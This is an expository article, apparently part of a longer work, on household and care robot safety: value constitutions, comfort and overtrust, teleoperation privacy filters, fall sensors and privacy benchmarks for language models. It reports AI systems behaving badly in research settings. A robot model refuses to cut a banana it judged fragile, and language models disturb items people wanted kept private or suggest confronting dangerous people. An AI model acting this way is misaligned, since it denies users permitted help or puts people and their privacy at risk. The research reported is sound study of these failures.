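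In the other condition, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it was given. Agreement was 80.9% when the model had a constitution and 33.6% when it didn't. A constitution therefore seems to help a well-behaved model only a little but a compromised one a lot.

Longer constitutions were not always better. The constitution with the headline score has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel, so few owners would read it. A 929-character text about what a good person would do reached 88.8% agreement in normal use, slightly more than the long constitution, but only 61.3% with the corrupted model. Amending a constitution can also make it worse. After ten rounds of amendment, agreement for Asimov's laws in normal use fell from 85.1% to 81.5%.

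In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also refused to let someone cut an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the first refusal as a mistake and the second as a moral judgement on which people disagree.

One of their generated constitutions has 64 rules, some of which apply to Ruth's hall. One requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, which favours taking everything. Two others require it to respect other people's property and to obtain consent before performing any action, and both protect Tom's frame. Taken literally, though, the consent rule would also make the robot ask before picking up each shoe. The rules cover several of the five targets but don't rank them, so the model still has to decide which comes first.

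### Which values people name

The scores for constitutions measure agreement with human raters, who may want different things from the people around a particular robot. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* asked people in and around a nursing home about a robot that would find residents, remind them of their therapy appointments and walk them there. The 23 participants were eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

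In the interviews, participants first said in their own words what mattered at each stage of the robot's job. They then received 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and chose the three most important for each stage. The cards included autonomy, calmness, courtesy, fairness, privacy, respect, safety and trust. Two focus groups covered similar themes, and the residents' group could watch a real robot.

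Participants named values related to safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy. The study also highlights calmness and collaboration, which earlier research had neglected. A robot that hurries a confused woman along the corridor may get her to therapy on time, but it fails to keep her calm. Collaboration was not on any of the cards, so the study would have missed it if it had used only the cards.

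Earlier work reviewed in the study shows that priorities depend on who is asked. In one project, medical staff and caregivers considered an older person who needs fall detection in the bathroom but asks the robot to stop filming. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect the request, while the caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. The two groups largely agreed about another case, in which someone ignores a robot's reminders to take medication.

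In another project, caregivers and people receiving care named ten values, and experts from the care and robot industries then ranked them, putting technological innovation and benefits to health and labour near the top and autonomy lower down. Two ethicists had put autonomy first in their framework for companion robots. When other researchers presented this framework to older people and their carers in several countries, they mostly agreed, except when safety was at risk.

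These are small studies of people imagining robots, and designers can't use them to decide how to weigh one value against another. But they do show that a robot aligned with a nursing home's staff may not be aligned with its residents. A company that consults only its buyers will probably hear little from those who have to live with the robots.

### Is value alignment the whole of safety?

Participants in these studies named safety, privacy and calmness as values alongside autonomy and respect. If all of these are values, it may seem odd to treat value alignment as just one of four kinds of safety. The argument that it contains the other three goes like this:

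1. People value an uninjured body, peace of mind and control over who observes them.
2. A robot is aligned to the extent that what it does fits what the people it affects value.
3. A robot that injures, distresses or exposes someone does not fit their values, unless they accept the harm for the sake of something they value more.
4. A fully aligned robot would therefore protect people's bodies, minds and privacy as far as they want it to, so value alignment is the whole of safety.

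This argument explains why we care about the other three kinds of safety and offers a way to settle conflicts between them. For example, we cannot use a force limit to decide whether a man should risk a bruise so that a robot can help him out of bed, but we might be able to use his own values.

Azeem and colleagues cite a safety researcher, Khlaaf, who says that a value-aligned system is not necessarily safe. Khlaaf defines alignment as meeting the system's intended goals, and a robot can hurt somebody while reaching its goal. This doesn't refute the argument above, because that argument's second premise covers everything the robot does, including how it reaches its goal.

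That broad premise creates a different problem, because the conclusion then holds only if mechanical faults count as failures of alignment. If a motor seizes and a humanoid falls on a toddler, the robot has not misunderstood anyone's values. Calling this a failure of alignment would make "aligned" mean little more than "nothing went wrong". A better understanding of Ruth's values would not improve a robot's grip, and Utomo's figures show how far judgement and physical skill can differ. ER 2 follows 97.9% of safety instructions, but the companion model that moves the robot's body succeeds in only 45.7% of attempts to pick something up from the floor and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag.

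The other three kinds of safety also have their own measures, and physical safety and privacy have limits that an outsider can check. A laboratory can test whether a robot's force stays below 280 newtons without asking anyone what they value, and a data protection authority can check whether a company deleted a recording. The nearest equivalent for alignment is agreement with human raters, but a success rate of 87.7% would be too low for a safety device such as a brake.

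Fixed limits also protect people whose values the robot doesn't know. A plumber who is in the house for twenty minutes needs protection from the moment he walks in. Even if an aligned robot would take his values into account because he is one of the people it affects, it would first have to learn them by watching and questioning him, which he may particularly dislike.

The argument is therefore right about the purpose of safety but is a poor guide to achieving it. If all protection depended on the robot's understanding of values, one misunderstanding could remove all of it at once. Google DeepMind itself uses semantic, physical and operational safeguards as separate layers, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

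A separate category for value alignment also draws attention to harms that the other three miss. Azeem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to ask women rather than men to do the laundry. A robot that did this every week would not injure anyone or reveal private information, and a family used to the arrangement might not be upset. It would still treat the women unfairly, and checking force limits, stress levels and privacy settings would not reveal the problem.

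## Physical safety against psychological safety

People can feel at ease with a robot that is about to injure them, just as a family can get used to a robot that treats some of them unfairly. People can also be tense around a robot that could hardly bruise anyone. A designer who works only on physical safety or only on psychological safety can make the other worse.

### Discomfort within the injury limits

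Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot, 1.18 m tall and weighing about 30 kg, walk straight towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s. The participants pressed a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they still found comfortable. If the whole robot had hit an adult's chest at that speed as one rigid block, the force would have been about 262 N by the contact formula, just under the factory limit of 280 N for a bump.

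When the robot had its arms by its sides, people stopped it at 62 to 66 cm on average, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. When it held its arms straight out, they stopped it at about 98 cm, and their comfort ratings fell from about 4.2 to 3.0 out of 7. The outstretched hands reached 45 cm in front of its chest, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm further away, so its hands came 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its chest had when its arms were down, even though they felt less comfortable.

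The experiment also used two rooms, one of them half as wide as the other. In the narrow room, participants rated their comfort lower and their pupils widened more, which can indicate stress or mental effort, but they stopped the robot at about the same distance. A robot that learned only from stopping distances would not detect this discomfort.

Gao and colleagues measured unease rather than fear. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) comes closer to measuring fear by asking people how severely the robot might injure them. Its developers tested it on 21 people who stood 4 m from a four-legged robot. The robot could travel no more than 3 m, so it could not reach them, however dangerous it seemed.

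A robot's speed also affects people's comfort, but much less than it affects the robot's kinetic energy. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk down a hallway towards a wheeled robot that steered around them. Half met it at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking speed, and half at 2.8 m/s, a jog. Doubling the speed quadruples the kinetic energy, but average comfort fell only from 4.04 to 3.56 out of 5. The faster speed is also more than five times the 0.54 m/s limit that the chest formula gives for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg.

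Most of these volunteers were young men, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots, so other people might be more cautious. The volunteers' answers are still a good reason not to set a speed limit by asking people what feels comfortable. A robot also can't easily judge people's comfort from its own movement. Jafari and colleagues combined six measurements, including speed, distance and the time left before a collision, but correctly classified people as comfortable or uncomfortable only 66% of the time, even on the data they had used to design the method.

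A robot does not always reassure people by slowing down. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), a manufacturing study, a robot seemed more hesitant, weaker and rougher to people when it decelerated while avoiding them.

The effect of a robot's gaze depends on whether people like the robot. In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) made a humanoid called Wakamaru behave likeably or unlikeably, and either look at people or look away. People who disliked it kept further away when it looked at them, and they also told it less about themselves. Those who liked it kept the same distance either way. A designer may add eye contact to show people that the robot has noticed them, but some will back away in response.

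### A safety score with a personal setting

One way to deal with this gap is to build people's perceptions into the measure of physical safety. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, propose a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For a robot and a person who are getting closer, it is

score = [(d − v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between them, v is the speed at which they approach each other and A is the robot's maximum deceleration, so v²/2A is the braking distance. D_min (0.46 m) and D_max (3.7 m) are boundaries from research on personal space. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The exponent ρ (rho) is the personal setting. For the same movement, a value below 1 raises the score and a value above 1 lowers it.

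Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 m/s² is 1.5 m away and approaching at 0.75 m/s. It needs 0.28 m to stop, so the bracketed term is (1.5 − 0.28 − 0.46) / 3.24, or about 0.23. The table applies values of ρ from the experiment to this movement.

| Setting | ρ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for perception | 1 | 0.23 |
| Average for people the robot carried | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Average for bystanders | 0.97 | 0.24 |
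| Highest value for a bystander | 2.87 | 0.02 |

These values come from a mock medical evacuation with 61 people, whose average age was 20. A wheeled robot carried 31 of them, and 30 watched it pass. The robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, or a hidden operator drove it at 0.5 m/s. Everyone rated six trips, and the researchers calculated the ρ that best fitted each person's answers. People who found the robot predictable tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.54 for those it carried and 0.49 for bystanders). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had fitted the scores to answers from the same questionnaires.

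Pandey and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign of feeling safer, but the people the robot carried, who had the low values, gave it worse safety ratings than bystanders did (4.23 against 5.46 out of 7). Their ρ may have been low because the robot came right up to them, since even a middling rating produces a low ρ at such a short distance. The paper also concludes that the carried people felt less safe in the second trial than in the first, because the model's score for them fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but their own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5.

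The robot used ρ = 1 for everyone, so the experiment did not test whether a personal setting makes people feel safer. A personal setting could also make them less safe. As a safeguard, the score is 0 for anyone within D_min plus the braking distance. But 3 cm outside that line, the score is about 0.01 with ρ = 1 and 0.26 with the average ρ of the people who were carried. Someone who trusts the robot too much would get a low ρ, and the robot would then treat a very short distance as fairly safe. A designer could avoid this by using ρ only to widen the gap for nervous people, never to shrink it below the minimum from the separation formula.

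### The humanoid that sits down

In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses. It is not a social robot, but Agility wants it to work near people without barriers. Agility says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (press release quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

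Sitting makes sense for a robot that falls over without power, because it then has less far to fall. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the emergency stop on an earlier Digit keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about humanoids in factories, describes the next step as a robot that recognises a person and powers off parts of itself, which a two-legged robot can do more safely once it is sitting.

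The idea that the robot is afraid comes from commentators. Pearl wrote that it seems to cower. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees in "apparent fear" when someone comes round a corner in the promotional video. Neither writer was alarmed, and Tangermann found the movement "oddly reassuring".

But they were watching a video. A worker who comes round the corner carrying a box may jump back, perhaps into the path of a forklift, when a large machine suddenly drops in front of him. If he takes the posture for fear or submission, he may also start to assume the robot will always give way, even when its sensors have missed him. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*), so we don't yet know how people will react after months of working beside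 it. Agility could learn part of the answer now by comparing how people react to a sudden drop and to a slower one that a light or sound announces.

### Following a robot through smoke

The worker who expects the robot to give way is overtrusting it. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported the best-known experiment on overtrust in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the hallway and a fire alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through.

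All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. Thirteen is a small group, though. If one in five such people would refuse to follow, all 13 would still follow about one time in eighteen.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers suggested. The volunteers may have guessed that there was no real fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. In smaller follow-up studies, people chose not to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. That is hard to explain as a sensible choice between two exits, although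 politeness could still account for it.

Later work from the same line of research suggests further limits to the original result. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) states that many factors remain unexplored and that the data are doubtful if people do not find the emergency convincing. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The original result may therefore overstate how many people would follow a robot out of a full building. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues analysed 14 people in another physical evacuation to predict how evacuees move, so their study is not a replication.

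People can also regain trust in a robot that makes mistakes while touching them. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made planned errors in a bathing task. Younger adults trusted it less at first, but their trust returned to its starting level while the errors continued. Their renewed trust may be reasonable if they had learned that the errors were harmless, but it would be overtrust if the same robot could also get the water temperature wrong.

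### Warnings, friendly faces and real ability

Some protective features cause stress. A robot that beeps whenever it moves gives people time to get out of the way, but the noise could wear down someone who lives with it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, 29 of the 41 participants said that the sound of the approaching robot influenced when they stopped it. A sudden stop can prevent a collision and still startle the person it protects. Keeping a distance causes less stress. In Jafari and colleagues' hallway study, comfort rose steeply up to a gap of about half a metre and then levelled off, so a wider gap did not bother people who only wanted to walk past. But a wider gap could well distress a man who has slipped halfway out of his chair and needs the robot to steady him.

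Friendly features have the opposite drawback. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research in which politeness, humanlike faces and speech tended to increase people's trust in robots, though none of these features makes a robot better at its job. Soft padding makes a bump gentler, but it also makes a robot look huggable, and a child may run up to hug it while it is carrying hot tea. We can't attribute the evacuation result to friendliness, however, because Robinette and colleagues did not compare a friendly robot with a plain one.

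A common remedy is to make a robot's appearance match its ability. A robot that understands only ten commands could have ten buttons and a few tones instead of a fluent human voice, and a robot with no information about a building's exits should not have "guide" written on its side. This could improve physical safety, because people would have less reason to overtrust the robot, and psychological safety, because they would be disappointed less often. A disappointing robot can make people feel unsafe, as Akalin and colleagues' unresponsive quiz robot did.

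Designers can take this too far. If a capable robot looks clumsy or menacing, an unsteady woman may refuse its arm and fall. A fixed appearance also can't match abilities that vary from task to task. The same robot may follow nearly every safety instruction but drop half of what it tries to pick up from the floor.

The robot therefore also has to show its limits while it is doing the task. The evacuation studies suggest that timing matters, because an error a few minutes before the emergency deterred nobody from following the robot, while errors during the emergency deterred at least some people. A guide robot that cannot find the way out of a fire should lower its pointing arms and announce the problem. A warning in the manual, or even a visible mistake the day before, would probably be much less effective.

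### Slow movement that people can predict

In many everyday situations, the same movement can serve both physical and psychological safety. Roboticists call a movement legible if people can tell early where the robot is going. If a robot approaches slowly and legibly, a collision does less damage, people have more time to step aside, and they are less likely to be startled.

Posture can help in the same way. Gao and colleagues considered a robot that had its arms straight out and had to come within 1.10 m of someone. They calculated that about 36% of people would stop the robot if it kept walking, but only about 8% would if it paused at 1.47 m, lowered its arms and then continued. Lowering the arms also moves the hands away from the person's face and chest. These figures are based on data from the same 41 people, and no one has yet tested how people react to a robot that pauses and lowers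 its arms in front of them.

Physical and psychological safety conflict again when the robot has no time to move slowly. If a toddler runs out from behind a sofa, the robot has to stop immediately, even if the sudden stop frightens her, because a fright usually passes sooner than a head injury heals. Legible movement also doesn't prevent overtrust, because it shows people where the robot is heading but not whether that is the right place to go. A guide robot could move slowly and smoothly while leading people to a room with no exit.

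## Physical safety against privacy

A robot has to sense people to avoid hurting them and to notice when they are already hurt. It can stop for a toddler who runs out from behind a sofa, for example, only if its sensors detect her in time. But the more a robot senses, the more private information it exposes. A camera that can detect whether a woman has slumped in her armchair also records what she is wearing, who is with her and which letters are on the table.

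Designers can sometimes protect privacy by using a less precise sensor and keeping the robot further from people. The formula for the minimum gap between a robot and a person includes an allowance for errors in locating the person. If a designer replaces a sharp camera with a coarse sensor that locates people 25 cm less precisely, the gap in the earlier example grows from 0.97 m to 1.22 m. The wider gap keeps the woman as safe as before. It is acceptable while the robot vacuums around her, but not when it has to take her arm or work out whether she is asleep or unconscious.

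### What a remote operator needs to see

The conflict is easiest to measure when a person steers the robot, because researchers can change what the operator sees and count the mistakes. An operator who sees less of the home learns less about the owner, but is more likely to break a vase or bump into someone. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) began with a survey that asked 50 people to imagine a distant worker using a robot to clean, tidy and cook in their home. Before the survey mentioned privacy, 44% named it as a concern, 36% named harm to people or property, and 24% worried that the robot would do its job badly.

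The respondents worried more about bedrooms and bathrooms than about kitchens, and more about bank statements than about jewellery. Most of the information the respondents considered very sensitive was in writing, so Butler and colleagues looked for video filters that would remove text but leave objects recognisable.

| Filter | What it does to the picture | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Smooths away small details | Text, but also the edges of objects |
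| Edge | Keeps only the outlines | Colour, materials and dirt |
| Superpixel | Groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour | Text and fine detail, while outlines stay sharp |
| Colour-skewed superpixel | Does the same, then swaps each hue for its opposite | Also the colours that give away a brand |

In another survey, 47 people looked at nine objects, including a credit card, a pregnancy test and an unmade bed, with and without each filter. They were most comfortable with the two superpixel filters. For every object, the colour-skewed version protected privacy significantly better than blur or edges did. When asked whether they would show operators clearer images if it meant better work, 59% said yes on certain conditions, such as keeping some objects or rooms obscured. Another 19% agreed unconditionally, and 16% refused.

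Then 18 people steered a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, from behind a barrier. They had four minutes to move three objects from a table into a box, and then took a quiz on what they had seen, such as whether there was any medication or political literature. Afterwards they steered the robot again, this time only to find out as much as possible. Each person did this with an unfiltered view, a view obscured by the colour-skewed filter, and a view that showed only plain boxes where the objects were. Butler and colleagues did not test the other three filters on operators.

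People put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the unfiltered one. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points better for privacy. Snooping doubled their quiz scores when the view was unfiltered, because they could push objects around to read the labels or hold them up to the camera. With the obscured view and the boxes, snooping did not significantly raise their scores.

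The boxes were hard to work with at first, but operators improved greatly with practice. Everyone received the three sets of objects in the same order, so some of that improvement may have come from the later sets being easier.

This is good evidence that an operator can tidy a table without reading the labels, but weak evidence about physical safety, because the study did not measure how often operators accidentally knocked over or damaged objects, and nobody was near the robot's arms. With only 18 operators, it could also have missed a modest difference in speed. The best filter for privacy might also hide hazards. Swapping each hue for its opposite turns a glowing red hob blue-green, and averaging similar colours could make a puddle on pale tiles invisible.

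### A sister or a stranger

A robot's video feed can feel harmless or intrusive depending on who is watching it. In Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues' *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), 64 people watched the same 16-second animation of a robot opening a fridge, looking inside and closing it. Some had read that their sister was steering the robot, and the rest that a home appraiser they had never met was steering it. Those who had read about the appraiser were much less comfortable (by 0.85 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they should be at home.

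Another of the four experiments measured privacy concerns directly. Sixty-five people imagined that someone invited to their party but unable to attend was touring their home through the robot. It looked them in the eye, opened a desk drawer, picked up a family photo and entered a messy bedroom with underwear in view. People were more concerned on all four measures when the guest was someone they had met that day than when he was a close friend. Forty-five of the 65 ranked opening the drawer as what bothered them most.

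The participants watched cartoons of someone else's home, so the effect may differ in size with real robots. Everyone in the party experiment imagined both guests, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. But that can't explain the fridge result, because each person in that experiment read about only one operator.

A friend may not always be the better choice. A woman might rather have a stranger in another city see her pregnancy test than her sister, who would know whose it was and might tell their mother. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on who receives it and under what norms. A friend is also likely to be less skilled than someone who steers robots for a living. Professional operators get the practice that made even the plain boxes workable, so a company could give them much stronger filters than a friend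 could manage with.

### Who can see through NEO

Owners of 1X's household humanoid, NEO, can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it does not know, according to the company's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The announcement does not mention what the expert sees. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee sees and hears through NEO during a session, although owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing.

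AI News' *1X's NEO home robot launches* reports that the operators are trained, work in the United States and need the owner's active consent each time they connect. These sessions may be frequent. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that human operators would do most of the work at first. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as a robot controlled by an operator in a VR headset.

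The Robot Report noted that 1X also promised zones the robot will never enter and a way to blur people's faces. Blurring faces protects a guest's identity, but it doesn't hide the written information that worried the people in Butler and colleagues' surveys. An operator could still read a bank statement on the kitchen counter. A filter that removes text would suit the chores better, because an operator can fold towels without reading anything.

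Blurring can also make the robot more dangerous. The Jerusalem Post describes a setting that blurs whole figures so that the operator cannot see them. If the filter hides a toddler's outline as well as her features, the operator may not notice her hand in the dishwasher door. Replacing her with a plain silhouette that keeps her exact position and posture would be safer. No-go zones have a similar drawback, since a robot barred from the bathroom cannot help someone who has fallen there.

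Some precautions need no extra sensing. NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This restriction prevents scalds and cuts without anyone having to watch the people in the room, but it probably also prevents NEO from cooking dinner.

Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. This scale combines two exchanges. Showing an operator the kitchen for half an hour gets the dishes done that afternoon. Letting 1X keep the video to train its AI may improve every NEO later, but the owner gets only a small share of that benefit and bears all the risk if someone leaks her video. She could reasonably accept the live session but refuse to let 1X keep the video.

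Many people seem to dislike giving up household data in exchange for help with chores. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let NEO train in their homes. The largest group, 409, was unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Respondents chose whether to reply, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion. It also had no option for a robot that does the chores without keeping the data.

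### Sensors that notice a fall

A robot that watches for falls has to sense people for much longer than an operator who comes in to do the dishes, because an older person may fall only once or twice a year, and unpredictably. Sensors other than colour cameras can partly resolve the earlier disagreement between medical staff and caregivers about filming in the bathroom, because software can recognise a fall without a picture of a naked body.

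| Sensor | What it measures | What it exposes | What can make it miss a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Visible light | Faces, nakedness, text, visitors | Darkness, furniture in the way |
| Depth camera | Distance to each point in view, usually by infrared light | Body shape, posture, way of walking | Strong sunlight, furniture in the way |
| Thermal sensor | Heat from surfaces | How many people are in a room, or in a bed | Radiators, hot water, thick blankets |
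| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Movement, and often breathing | A slow slide to the floor |

A colour camera reveals the most about people and also gives the software the most information. A depth camera can't capture the writing on a letter, but someone who knows the family may still recognise a person in its images by her walk. A coarse thermal sensor shows people only as warm patches. Radar works in darkness and steam, and its signals can pass through thin walls and doors. A robot parked in the hall might detect that two people are breathing in a bedroom, which a camera outside the closed door could not do. Manufacturers can still easily present radar as the private option because it produces nothing that looks like a photograph.

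Laboratory accuracy figures are a poor guide to choosing a fall sensor. Researchers can't ask frail people to fall, so they usually test on healthy volunteers who drop onto a mat, and who move very differently from an eighty-year-old sliding slowly down a wall.

False alarms can be a privacy problem as well as an inconvenience. Suppose a detector catches 95% of falls and mistakes 1% of ordinary movements for a fall. A woman who sits, bends or lies down 40 times a day makes 14,600 such movements a year, which produces 146 false alarms. If she falls twice, about 99% of the alarms are false. A robot that responds to each alarm by connecting an operator to its camera would let a stranger see her nearly 150 times a year. A more discreet sensor with a 3% false-alarm rate would raise that number to about 440, so it might expose her more overall.

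The robot can avoid most of these camera checks by asking her whether she is all right and switching on the camera only if she doesn't answer, since she can usually answer during a false alarm. This works less well for someone who is deaf or has dementia, and a woman who is asked three times a week may start to ignore the robot.

### Testing whether models can weigh the two

Filters and sensors limit what a robot takes in, but its AI model still has to decide what to do with the rest, including when an emergency justifies an intrusion. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 language models with EAPrivacy, a benchmark of more than 400 scenarios at four levels, in over 60 settings such as homes, offices and hospitals. Instead of pictures or sound, the models received a structured list of objects and positions, with written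 cues such as a description of five people at a table or continuous speech.

| Level | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensitive objects | Find a passport or similar item among 3 to 30 ordinary ones | Found it in 26% to 96% of cases |
| 2. Changing surroundings | Pick the most appropriate of three actions | At best 59% right (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 3. Task against privacy | Do a job without disturbing something a person wants kept private | Disturbed it in 71% to 98% of cases |
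| 4. Social norm against privacy | Recognise that an urgent norm, such as preventing harm, comes first | GPT-5 rated 94–95% of actions correctly, Claude 3.5 Haiku 84% |

At level 1, the models also listed many objects as sensitive that posed no privacy risk. Fourteen of the 16 tended to interpret "sensitive" as dangerous or fragile, and named things like a knife or a glass cup. The word's ambiguity may partly explain this, but people will also use ambiguous words when they talk to household robots.

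Level 2 kept the set of actions fixed and changed the situation. For example, cleaning an office is fine when it is empty but intrusive during a private meeting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 59%, and its nearest rivals scored 55%. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 18%, below the 33% expected from guessing. When models were wrong, they mostly chose a neutral action rather than the worst one, so a score of 59% does not mean that the robot would invade someone's privacy in the other 41% of cases. The published scores all fit a set of 22 questions, and if that is the number, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by one answer.

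According to the paper's summary, models put the task before a privacy request in up to 86% of cases, but the full results go up to 98%. The word "request" is slightly misleading, because in a typical level 3 scenario nobody asks the model for privacy. The model learns that someone has hidden a gift on a desk and is whispering about a surprise party, and is then ordered to move everything off the desk, without being told to leave the gift alone. The models also did badly at the task itself, completing at most 21% of it without a violation, partly because some tried to grab objects from underneath others.

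The same models did much better when they only had to choose the best of three actions, one of which disturbed the gift. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting always chose a harmless action, although it had disturbed the private item in 78% of its own plans. This test was easy, since random guessing would succeed two times in three. Even so, a robot can apparently carry out an action that its model would reject in a multiple-choice test.

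Level 4 is the closest to the conflict between physical safety and privacy. For example, a cry for help and erratic silhouettes behind a neighbour's window should lead the model to alert the authorities, although that intrudes on the neighbours. According to Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku disregarded the social norm more than 15% of the time when rating single actions. When choosing between a right and a wrong action, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 96% of the time and GPT-5 made no mistakes.

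GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes identified the threat but suggested confronting the dangerous person directly instead of calling security. These errors did not come from excessive respect for privacy, and a robot that made them could get somebody hurt.

A high score at level 4 also doesn't show that a model can recognise when it shouldn't intervene, because Shen and colleagues chose emergencies in which the norm clearly outweighs privacy. The benchmark has no scenario in which a cry for help comes from a television, so a model that treated every noise as an emergency could do very well. To test whether a robot can weigh safety against privacy, researchers would need pairs of scenarios with similar cues, where intervening is right in one and wrong in the other. Five raters with PhD-level education, familiar with American norms, provided the human judgements, and people elsewhere may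 disagree with them about when safety outweighs privacy.

### When models have to look for themselves

A robot receives images and sound, not a list of objects. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore built a simulator with pictures, video and audio for *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* and tested 12 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The newest models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

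From a distance, the models found fewer of the sensitive items as the scene became more cluttered, whereas people found nearly all of them. With up to three progressively closer views, most models found around 80%, however cluttered the scene was. This is a problem for privacy because the robot may have to examine a sheet of paper up close to discover that it is a medical record, which the owner would like to prevent. The robot could do this check on its own computer, delete the image and keep only a note to leave that paper alone. Owners could also mark sensitive objects themselves, as Butler and colleagues suggest, so that the robot doesn't have to inspect them.

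When the social situation changed, the best model, Qwen3.5, chose the most appropriate action 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 64% of the time. In one scenario, nine out of ten models chose to talk to a resident while delivering water, even when she was on a phone call.

In the hardest scenarios, the model's input showed someone hiding an item and explaining why it should stay private. Someone else then asked the robot to move everything. Of three possible actions, the model had to select the two harmless ones and leave out the one that touched the hidden item. Gemini 3.1 Pro got this exactly right in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for guessing and 30% or less for nearly all the other models. It often failed by doing too little, skipping almost a quarter of the harmless actions. Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite did too much, selecting all three actions more than half the time.

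More reasoning did not reliably help. It made Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 more likely to follow the explicit order, and Shen and colleagues found similar effects in the earlier benchmark. Replacing the audio with text made little difference, so poor audio recognition doesn't explain the results.

The two benchmarks differ too much to treat the difference between 59% and 65% as a measure of progress. Companies have also released stronger models since the spring of 2026, and these may do better. More importantly for physical safety, Wang and colleagues did not include a counterpart to level 4. GPT-5 did well on emergencies, but it was given written cues that described the danger, whereas a robot outside a door has to work out from a muffled thud whether there is any.

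### The ethical black box

After an accident, an investigator needs to know what the robot sensed and why it acted as it did. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" for this purpose. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store the robot's sensor readings, decisions and motor commands, with the time of each.

The accidents at robot shows in China illustrate the value of records. The injured girl's mother in Xiangyang had surveillance footage to rely on, but the kick in Urumqi remains unexplained. A record of the commands sent to the robot might have shown whether the operator pressed the wrong button, the software failed or an intruder had taken control. Without one, a family has to rely on the explanation of the manufacturer or operator, who may be liable.

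But a cockpit is a workplace, and pilots know the recorder is running. A home robot's recorder would also capture arguments, visitors and children in the bath. It might keep these recordings for years even if no one ever needed them, and anyone who obtained them would have a detailed account of the household.

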